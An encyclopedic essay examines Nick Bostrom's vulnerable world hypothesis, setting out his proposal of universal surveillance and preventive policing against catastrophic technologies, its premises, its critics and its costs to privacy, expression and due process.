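# Surveillance and preventive policing against existential risk, and their costs to civil liberties

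## What is proposed, and against which dangers

Some philosophers and scholars of catastrophic risk believe that technology may one day let one person or a small group kill on a scale that only states have managed so far. They argue that a general defence against such people would require close surveillance of the whole population and police able to intervene before an attack. Hardly anyone who writes about this prospect is enthusiastic about it. The best-known writer on the idea stops short of endorsing it and concedes that the same surveillance and policing could help a despot suppress a rebellion.

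The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in November 2019. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends an encrypted feed to remote computers, where AI software infers what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software flags something, an officer at a monitoring station looks and listens, and can then speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom adds some privacy protections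 (the software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them) and close supervision of the officers. He calls the tag a "freedom tag", and explains in a note that the name is deliberately Orwellian, to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use the device.

The official purpose is to give states the power to make certain acts virtually impossible, above all acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose, most obviously mass murder. Much of the dispute is about whether the purpose would stay that narrow.

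### Destruction by one person or a few

Bostrom fears a technology so destructive and easy to use that the few people willing to use it would, between them, bring civilisation down. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. They might have different motives, such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion that goes wrong, or curiosity about what would happen.

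The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still create this danger. A weapon that destroys a single city would create it if an average person could make one, because hundreds of people might each destroy a city. Bostrom also imagines a biological agent that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make, with a single release being enough to kill billions. If the same five people could make only one small nuclear bomb in that year, the danger might not qualify, because most cities would probably escape.

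Surveillance of individuals is proposed as a remedy for malicious people acting alone or in small groups. It offers little against war between states, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make such wars more likely. It is not essential against slow collective harms such as carbon emissions, because governments can hold polluters to account afterwards and can tolerate missing a few. It also does not help with an experiment whose danger nobody has noticed.

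### How bad is bad enough

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second kind includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Surveillance and preventive policing meant to reduce existential risk could conceivably lead to such a tyranny.

Bostrom uses a lower threshold for his main argument, "civilisational devastation", which he defines as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Both figures are well outside modern experience. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and the two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the world's population. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression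 and mostly recovered within a few years.

He chose the lower bar because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He presumes that even people deeply suspicious of government surveillance would accept a large increase if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. But some of the strongest arguments for reducing existential risk rest on the loss of all future generations, and a disaster that kills about one person in seven and leaves the rest to rebuild does not obviously cause that loss. Anyone who defends universal surveillance by appeal to the whole human future therefore needs the higher bar, and evidence that the danger reaches it.

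Even the lower threshold excludes some weapons that could kill a million people. In Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), Phil Torres, a scholar of catastrophic risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, borrowed the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word "omniviolence" for what can result as destructive technology spreads and lets smaller groups kill more people. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people program a swarm of one-inch drones, each carrying a gram or two of explosive, and three trucks deliver some ten million of them to New York. If one drone in ten finds a target, a million people die. Three attackers have never killed close to that many people, but the toll is less than a thousandth of what Bostrom's definition requires.

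### Watching everyone, and acting first

Mass surveillance collects information on a whole population without prior suspicion of anyone in it. Targeted surveillance starts from a suspect. For example, a detective who has grounds to think that a particular person is planning a crime needs, in most democracies, some form of authorisation to tap that person's phone. The freedom tag is a nearly pure case of mass surveillance. Bostrom also mentions a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. Whether that counts as targeted depends on how long the list is and how easily someone can be added to it.

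Another proposal, chokepoint monitoring, is to watch key materials and equipment instead of people. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody else needs a machine for making it. He thinks it may be prudent to begin with such measures, but warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. They would fail against a weapon that could be made from common household ingredients.

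Preventive policing, the other half of the proposal, means monitoring and intervening to stop a crime before anyone commits it. Criminal justice mostly works after the crime, when police investigate, courts punish, and the prospect of punishment deters others. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and society survives those failures. It would not survive them with the weapons Bostrom has in mind. Punishment comes too late if the first offence is the catastrophe, and the threat of it does not deter people who accept their own ruin, even if they are certain to be caught. Police would therefore have to intercept attacks far more reliably than any force has managed. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis follows from this reasoning. It claims that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger policing,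 global governance or both.

### The liberties at stake

The most obvious loss would be privacy, since a device that hears every conversation and sees everything its wearer types leaves very little private life, whatever the software blurs. Freedom of expression and freedom of association would also suffer, though less directly. Bostrom grants that people who believe all their words are on the record may become guarded, bland and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives could no longer rely on anonymity for protection. This is usually called a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech, reading or company because somebody may be watching.

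Preventive policing threatens a different kind of protection, including the presumption of innocence and the protection from arbitrary detention. The presumption of innocence requires the state to prove guilt. A system that examines everybody all the time is hard to reconcile with that principle, since it treats each person as a possible culprit until the software clears them. Arbitrary detention is imprisonment without lawful and adequate grounds. Bostrom lists extreme measures that states without universal monitoring might try, including locking up anyone whom some set of "unreliable indicators" gives more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. About ninety-nine in a hundred of the people who only just cross that threshold would never have made the attempt.

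The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that most states have joined, protects all of these liberties, but not all of them absolutely. States may limit expression and association for national security, for instance, if the limits are lawful and necessary. So a defender of preventive surveillance need not reject human rights law, but has to show that the danger is real enough, and the alternatives poor enough, to make restrictions on this scale necessary.

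### From Bill Joy to the TED stage

The underlying fear is older than Bostrom's paper. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) observed that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials, closely guarded information or large-scale activity. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to empower "extreme individuals".

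Joy proposed relinquishment, an agreement to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, rather than watching everybody. Relinquishment may still require a fair amount of surveillance because, as Joy recognized, someone would have to verify compliance. Inspectors would need a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering commercial laboratories and cyberspace. He expected strong resistance to the "loss of privacy and freedom of action".

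Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, raised surveillance of the public as an option in a 2003 book, published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100, a figure that Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called eye-catching but "pretty much guesswork". Engineered pathogens worried Rees most. According to Turney, he had bet $1,000 that their accidental or deliberate release would kill a million people by 2020, and hoped to lose. Reviewers found few remedies in the book. Turney identified little beyond narrowing the gap between rich and poor and tolerating surveillance of a kind once confined to police states. Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, likewise took the main suggestion to be that people may have to accept vastly more intrusive surveillance, and thought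 Rees seemed ready to contemplate the loss of personal freedom.

Rees has explained elsewhere why biological and cyber threats cannot be monitored the way nuclear weapons are. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon in a garage, he told the Academy of Achievement, and the work is conspicuous enough for inspectors to monitor. Guarding against lone attackers who misuse biological or cyber technology brings security into conflict with freedom and privacy. In a lecture reported in Açık Radyo's *Terror or error*, he asked whether civilisation could be kept safe without sacrificing too much privacy, diversity and individualism. This is much more hesitant than the position his reviewers took from the book.

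Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that the costs of curtailing civil liberties should be weighed against the benefits of reducing catastrophic risks. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human moral psychology has not kept up with human power, and that liberal democracies may need both citizens with better moral motivation and less privacy.

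Bostrom turned these worries into a general hypothesis with defined terms, then described in some detail the police system it seemed to call for. Bostrom (2019) presented the idea to a wide audience that April, before the journal version of the paper came out, in *How civilization could destroy itself*, a conversation in Vancouver with Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED. TED's summary of the talk focuses on the "black ball", his image for an invention that destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and does not mention surveillance. The press focused on surveillance. Business Insider (2019) reported that an Oxford philosopher thought mass surveillance might be "the only way to save humanity from doom". Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, followed with *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, and Futurism's *Big Brother* concluded that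 Bostrom seemed to prefer constant surveillance to the end of civilisation.

Bostrom objected to this reading. He told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and that it identifies what a general capacity to survive a black ball would require. On stage he had spoken of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". Cherwell also described an AI that alerts officers to signs of a possible black ball "idea", but the software in the paper classifies what people are doing. Searching for dangerous thoughts would give police a far wider remit than searching for preparations.

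Still, the headlines had some basis. Bostrom calls his conclusion a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of something but may be outweighed, and he leaves the weighing to others. But he also writes that anyone who takes the reason into account should favour stronger surveillance more than before. In the Nautilus essay, Torres conveyed this balance better than the news reports did. Torres found the Panopticon dystopian, yet possibly better than one global catastrophe after another.

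### What a defender has to show

The case for the system depends first on whether it is needed. Torres allows that new technologies may empower individuals less than expected, or that defences may outpace attacks, and either would greatly weaken the argument. The system must also work, which by Bostrom's own account depends on how long an attacker takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. If the attacker is a biologist working at an ordinary bench, an observer might not be able to tell the difference.

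The system would restrict the liberties already described, and a later government might turn it on its opponents. Somebody would also have to control it. In *End of the world?*, a review of Rees's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Robert Park thought that "who should decide" was the most important question the book raised. He had risky scientific experiments in mind, but the question matters more for a police system that must cover the whole world, since one state that refused to watch its citizens could shelter the one attacker the system needed to stop. Bostrom accepts that, under his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could impose the system on everybody else.

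## The argument for universal surveillance, premise by premise

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. The rest have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mix of good and bad. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that people have been particularly careful about what they invent. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything.

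The comparison can't establish what is in the urn. A long run of white balls suggests that black ones are rare, but one could still be among the balls not yet drawn. Bostrom also admits that the simple version is unrealistic. Inventions depend on one another, as if elastic bands joined some of the balls, and researchers often have clues about what they will find, as if a ball's texture hinted at its colour. With these corrections, policy might steer research away from danger, which would be impossible if every draw were blind.

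### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

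In this history Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he wins over Einstein and then President Roosevelt, and the United States closes its university physics departments, the dismissed physicists wonder what the danger is, and some guess correctly. One of them shows off by telling a colleague, and another publishes because he opposes the ban. Scientists abroad also make the discovery on their own.

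The government could then try to remove the ingredients. Civilisation cannot do without metal, and although a state could ban glass production, existing glass would remain available for a long time. Meanwhile, individuals destroy many cities. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials and enforce the rules with paid informers, police raids and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic version, order collapses until nobody is able to put a bomb together. Even in the better outcome, therefore, the state adopts surveillance, but in a brutal form and only after secrecy and bans have failed.

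The story shows that the difficulty of making nuclear weapons was a fact of physics that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that an equally destructive weapon exists that is much easier to make. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), tries to make the possibility seem less remote. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so energy is not what makes bombs expensive. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire and would find it absurd that a spark and a little oxygen could burn up the landscape, but once they understood the chemistry, anyone could start the blaze.

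Nielsen calls such things "recipes for ruin". He argues that a simple process capable of destroying the world could exist on Earth even though none has occurred by accident. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter has arisen by accident, whereas people who understand the theory can search where the dangerous ones are likely to be. This removes one reason for thinking that no recipes for ruin exist, but it is not evidence that any do.

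### The hypothesis itself

The vulnerable world hypothesis, stated exactly, is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where almost everyone abhors the act.
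- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states believe that their vital security is at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Even today's best-governed countries are in this condition. Nielsen notes that Bostrom defines two of the three features by what the world lacks. This matters later in the argument because, if the problem is a lack of surveillance and interception, the obvious remedy is more of both.

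The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because it depends on technological development continuing and the semi-anarchic condition persisting. A change in either would be a way out. A particular vulnerability can also close, for example when an affordable defence becomes available. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

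Others are more doubtful, or look for positions in between. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned of the downsides of relying too much on governance. Nielsen proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He treats this and the vulnerable world hypothesis as ends of a range. The middle of that range deserves more attention than it gets. A one-in-ten chance that new weapons would devastate civilisation this century, for example, would be alarming and would justify a good deal of effort, but it would fall well short of "extremely likely".

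### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types by who does the damage and why. Watching individuals is central to defending against one type and much less useful against the others.

"Easy nukes" is a type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The freedom tag is meant to address this danger, and in this case the state does need to see what individuals are doing.

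In a type-2b vulnerability, many ordinary people each do a little damage because they have an incentive to. In Bostrom's example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so emissions lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Penalties after the fact would be enough in that case, but others might require real-time surveillance. Bostrom imagines a growing mob that kills anyone who refuses to join, and an invention that lets criminal enterprises expand far beyond their present scale. Even perfect domestic enforcement would not solve a global problem unless enough governments agreed to adopt the rules.

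Type 2a concerns powerful actors, usually states, that can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Surveillance of private citizens would not change that incentive. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect some of the other's missile submarines to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, nuclear weapons easier to destroy and missile launches hard to detect. Striking first would then have looked fairly safe, and waiting very dangerous, so mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted.

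Bostrom fears that stronger domestic control would make such wars more likely, because the bloodiest of them have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. But he allows that surveillance might instead help states verify arms treaties. In a note, he describes a special case of type 2a in which governments kill large parts of their own populations because an AI police force can suppress any revolt and robots can replace the workers. He thinks rulers in such a position would often have less reason to kill, since they would already be secure and rich. Still, a police system built to stop type-1 attackers could create one of the conditions for this kind of disaster.

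The remaining type, type 0, is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. In 1942 Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and fortunately they were correct. Bostrom's purest example of type 0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. An officer watching the laboratory would see respectable scientists doing approved work. More caution could help, unless a less cautious group then ran the same experiment.

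The surveillance that Bostrom calls necessary for "general" protection would therefore protect mainly against type 1 vulnerabilities. He claims that it would stabilise most vulnerabilities only if combined with effective global governance.

### The argument in five premises

Bostrom does not number his premises, but his case for watching everyone amounts to this:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point give individuals or small groups the power to devastate civilisation.
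2. Some of the people who have that power will use it.
3. Giving up technology, changing people's motives, restricting access and deterrence cannot protect civilisation against all such technologies.
4. Surveillance of everyone, with police able to intercept attackers, could do so.
5. Some states would refuse to watch their populations, and one refusal could be enough for a catastrophe, so the world also needs global governance strong enough to make them comply.

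Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason to favour stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He describes its strength as "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom supports the second premise mainly on statistical grounds, since in a population of billions even a very rare motive will occur in many people. Most of his reasoning concerns the third premise, because he has to rule out the alternatives one by one. The fourth depends on whether watchers could recognise an attack in time.

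Bostrom first considers giving up technology. Stopping all technological development would require inventive activity to cease almost everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make it easier to produce material for bombs. More broadly, he supports "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He expects this to buy time, but it offers no lasting solution where destruction remains much easier than defence.

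Changing people's motives is less promising. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, so he treats it as about equally likely to let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. If one user is enough to kill everyone, it hardly matters whether there are 1,000 potential users or 500. Halving their number changes the outcome only when the remaining attackers would fall just short of causing devastation. On a logarithmic scale, the range from one million deaths to eight billion spans nearly four factors of ten, and halving the number of attackers moves the threshold for devastation by about three-tenths of one factor. It would therefore make a difference in at most about 8 per cent of the range,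 which agrees with Bostrom's estimate.

Access restrictions can apply to both information and materials. Censorship fails when other people can rediscover the secret, and it can backfire. Bostrom thinks the public quarrel over whether to publish certain avian flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Controlling materials fails against a weapon made from household ingredients. Screening laboratory staff can help while a technology still requires experts, but that period may last only a matter of years.

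Deterrence does not work on people who accept their own ruin. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brewer (2022) points out that many violent groups use destruction as a means to something else, and that governments may be able to bargain with them. That leaves a smaller group who want destruction for its own sake, but their smaller number offers limited comfort if one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

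The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that Bostrom's phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous and overlooks an alternative, which is that development could continue under direction. All three features of the semi-anarchic condition concern what happens after a dangerous invention appears, but in his view undirected innovation is just as anarchic. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in some computer games, so that people could locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. The map need not be complete, he says, just as a good car mechanic can tell what is likely to fail without a complete description of every part.

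The proposal weakens the third premise to the extent that such a map is possible. Ćirković places the burden of proof on those who call it impossible, citing Auguste Comte's mistaken belief that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. However, a map of the most dangerous inventions would also guide anyone looking for them, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing dangerous information. Somebody would also have to stop laboratories everywhere from working in the areas marked as dangerous. That might require inspecting a few thousand laboratories, which is far less intrusive than watching eight billion people. Ćirković presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's framework rather than a refutation. He adds that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims towards apocalyptic hatred, so heavy-handed surveillance could create some of the people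 it is meant to catch. His main illustration is a character in a novel by Liu Cixin, which makes the idea worth investigating but does not establish how often this happens.

The fifth premise extends the system to every country, because a single state that refused to take part could shelter the one attacker needed to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom writes that if one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, a state that refused the necessary safeguards would be "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. The premise is strong for weapons that need only one user and whose effects spread across borders. It is weaker for weapons that destroy a single city, because a state that refused to watch its citizens would mostly be risking its own cities, unless attackers could carry the weapons abroad.

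Bostrom ties the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance, taken together, to the probability of the whole hypothesis. The case for watching individuals depends mainly on the type-1 part. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a probability of 20 per cent and thinks half of this comes from arms races between states. The probability relevant to watching everyone is then nearer 10 per cent, and the chance that the system would fail or arrive too late weakens the case further. Given what is at stake, the remaining reason could still be weighty. But it is only a reason in favour, so a person could accept all five premises and consistently oppose the system because of its drawbacks.

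### From the only general protection to the best policy

Universal surveillance could be the only general protection against type-1 vulnerabilities and still not be the best policy to adopt. A general protection is one that works across the whole class, including against weapons that nobody has thought of. A government with limited money and public trust also has to ask which dangers are likely, how much of the risk cheaper measures would remove, and what harm each measure would do.

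If controls on laboratories, materials and equipment removed nine-tenths of the danger, for example, universal surveillance could remove at most the remaining tenth, but it would harm privacy and freedom just as much as it would without those controls. Bostrom's own advice to begin with partial measures fits this reasoning.

A defender can reply that the remaining tenth persists. An annual risk of one in a thousand adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century and more than 60 per cent over a thousand years. This is a serious objection to relying on partial measures for ever. But it assumes that the annual risk stays constant, and Bostrom accepts that better protective technology can close vulnerabilities. Policing is also imperfect, so the fair comparison is between two imperfect defences over the same period.

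Brewer's version of the argument includes the premise that worldwide surveillance is the "best" way to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. Bostrom doesn't argue for anything that strong, but his analysis needs something like it to justify a decision to build the system. Brewer rejects the premise. Alternatives include holding back some kinds of research, monitoring who buys certain materials, and giving dangerous knowledge only to people who have passed strict psychological screening. Brewer also worries that a government with one apparently excellent system would neglect the others and have nothing to fall back on when that system failed.

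### Is surveillance necessary by definition?

One objection to Bostrom is that universal surveillance is unnecessary because better vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered pathogen. His defenders answer that a pathogen vaccines could easily defeat would not be a type-1 vulnerability. By definition, a type-1 technology makes devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic condition, and a world in that condition can still have vaccines and masks. Anyone who calls a technology type 1 is therefore already assuming that such defences are too weak or too late.

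Much of the case that surveillance is necessary comes from Bostrom's definitions, but not all of it. If type 1 means "devastating unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition", it is true by definition that the world must leave that condition to be safe from it. Bostrom also defines one of the exits as acquiring reliable surveillance and interception. Whether the other exits would be enough is still open to argument, and he gives substantive reasons for doubting that anyone could change human motives enough.

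The argument then depends on its first premise. To establish a type-1 vulnerability, a defender must show that a weapon is cheap and deadly, and also that existing and foreseeable defences would fail against it, across the world, badly enough to make devastation extremely likely. Nielsen similarly points out that recipes for ruin depend on facts about the world as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a molecule or virus can start a pandemic, for instance, depends on what human immune systems can already recognise. Evidence that dangerous biology is getting easier counts towards a type-1 vulnerability but does not prove one, because Bostrom's sense of "dangerous" is much stricter than the ordinary one.

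### What Bostrom recommends

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom advocates universal surveillance or only analyses when it would be necessary. He says he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against, and he warns readers not to assume that he says little about the drawbacks because he thinks they are weak. His argument supports a general expansion of police powers only where this would help create the narrow power to stop acts that almost everyone opposes.

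Yet the paper opens with a box headed "Policy Implications". There he writes that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions. In some scenarios, he adds, the system would have to exist before the invention does. The claim is conditional: he states what a certain kind of safety requires, without saying that it justifies the surveillance. A hurried reader could easily take it for advice, though, because of the heading.

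People argued about this ambiguity in an online exchange in 2022. A critic who favours rapid technological progress wrote that, if Bostrom is right, governments must watch and control everyone on Earth even if the hypothesis has only a small chance of being true. One commenter replied that Bostrom does not claim this, and that the passage concerns an imagined pathogen with which a single attacker could kill billions. The critic conceded that his wording had been loose, but pointed to the policy box as evidence that Bostrom does recommend surveillance if black balls exist. Another commenter thought that the critic had overstated the case, and that Bostrom should have been clearer because so many readers had got the same impression.

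The commenters have the stronger case on the disputed passage. The critic quoted Bostrom as saying that no state may fail to set up the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, but left out the parenthesis that follows, in which Bostrom allows "whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent malicious use with virtually perfect reliability. So even in this extreme case, Bostrom requires near-perfect prevention, and surveillance is his leading candidate for achieving it.

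The critic's main objection still stands after the correction. He argued that a worldwide surveillance state would increase existential risk, through tyranny and its own pursuit of dangerous weapons, and would therefore be a bad idea even for someone who cared only about survival. Bostrom's disclaimers about privacy and other values do not address this argument. Bostrom concedes in a note that stronger policing or global governance could in theory raise civilisation's total vulnerability. If surveillance did so, a person could accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still oppose surveillance on safety grounds alone.

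## Would anyone do it, and could defences suffice?

The case for watching everyone depends on whether people would carry out attacks, as well as on what weapons they could get. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a world of over eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 people. He bases the one-in-a-million estimate on the variety of human character and cites no survey or crime figures for it.

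In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) begin with the same observation and think it almost certain that "at least a handful" of people will want to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's figure of 8,000 is about a thousand times larger, but it includes anyone who would destroy one city. A person who would do that for revenge or ransom might well refuse to release a disease that could kill his own children. The larger number therefore applies to weapons that destroy one city at a time, and it would be a mistake to use it for a pathogen that could kill everyone.

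### People who wanted a catastrophe

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. Anyone who meant to cause human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. This rules out most states and political terrorists. North Korea and al-Qaeda, for example, want to change the world and go on living in it, and even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group he hopes will survive. Torres concludes that fewer kinds of people would want an existential catastrophe than one might suspect.

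Bostrom's threshold of civilisational devastation is lower than extinction, so more people could qualify. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four goals dangerous people may have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Someone could achieve any of the first three without wanting to die or wanting everyone else to, so counting only those who seek extinction would understate the danger Bostrom describes.

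Torres thinks that people with private grievances are probably the most numerous group. Torres's main example is the massacre at Columbine High School in 1999, in which two students killed thirteen people. They had also built propane bombs, which failed to explode and could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks that the pair would have pressed a doomsday button. That is a guess, since hating a school is very different from hating humanity. Another of Torres's examples suggests that a man prepared to die for revenge may still set limits on it. In 2004 a Colorado welder named Marvin Heemeyer, angry about a zoning dispute, demolished much of his town's centre with an armoured bulldozer and then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some residents said that he had taken care not to injure anyone.

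Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best evidence that an organised group can want a catastrophe and work towards it. As Kallenborn and Ackerman recount, its leader came to believe that the group had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After he failed to win a seat in parliament, Aum sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

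Kallenborn and Ackerman take Aum as an example of ambition far exceeding capability. Bostrom argues that Aum and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. He therefore expects that civilisation would fall within a few years if five semi-skilled people could make a world-killing pathogen in a year. The two readings are compatible, because Aum's history supports the premise that somebody would use such a weapon but also shows that an organisation with many more than five members could not make one in the 1990s.

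### How rarely motive and competence meet

A group can divide up work that a lone attacker would have to do alone, but it must persuade its members to take part. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that few belief systems could lead a whole group to seek the end of humanity. They discuss apocalyptic religion, extreme environmentalism, and a moral theory on which ending all life would be a kindness because it would end all suffering. They know of no violent group that has adopted that theory. One environmentalist group, RISE, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small, enlightened cadre. Surveillance of such groups can be targeted, because intelligence services can look for organisations that hold these beliefs and check what they are able to do.

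Sometimes one person has both the motive and the skill to carry out an attack. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. The United States now vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom points out that an attacker could look for a country with laxer rules.

As an invented example, suppose 8,000 people are willing to attack, one person in a thousand has the necessary skills, and willingness and skill are unrelated. About eight people would then have both. If one in twenty of them succeeded, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.4. The true figure could be much lower, because people bent on mass murder may be less likely to complete a long scientific training. It would be much higher if a weapon became so easy to make that skill no longer mattered,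 which is the situation Bostrom fears.

### Would fewer attackers make the world safer?

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of type-1 risk. This estimate depends on his assumption that a weapon's killing power could fall anywhere in a range of nearly four tenfold steps, with each step about equally likely.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not fit well with his other figure. If 8,000 people each killed a million, they would kill everyone on Earth. Half as many attackers would still kill more than three times the 1.2 billion that Bostrom's definition requires, so halving a residual of that size would make no difference anywhere in the range. The estimate of 5 or 10 per cent makes sense only if no more than a couple of thousand people would attack.

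The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption about killing power. A hundred attackers would each have to kill 12 million people to devastate civilisation, and fifty would each have to kill 24 million. If each tenfold step in killing power were ten times less likely than the one before, rather than equally likely, a weapon that could kill 24 million would be half as likely as one that could kill 12 million, so halving the residual from a hundred attackers to fifty would halve the risk. Nobody has the data to choose between these assumptions, and Bostrom says only that the uniform one is "arguably" right.

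When one successful attack would be enough to cause a catastrophe, halving the expected number of successes may barely reduce the risk. If chance alone determines how many attacks succeed, and the expected number is eight, at least one success is almost certain. Halving the expected number to four still leaves a 98 per cent chance. But if the expected number is 0.4, as in the invented example above, halving it reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 33 per cent to 18 per cent. Bostrom is considering cases where the expected number is high, since he has already assumed a type-1 vulnerability. A government does not know whether the number is high or low, and the record of failed and clumsy attackers is a reason to take the low case more seriously than Bostrom does.

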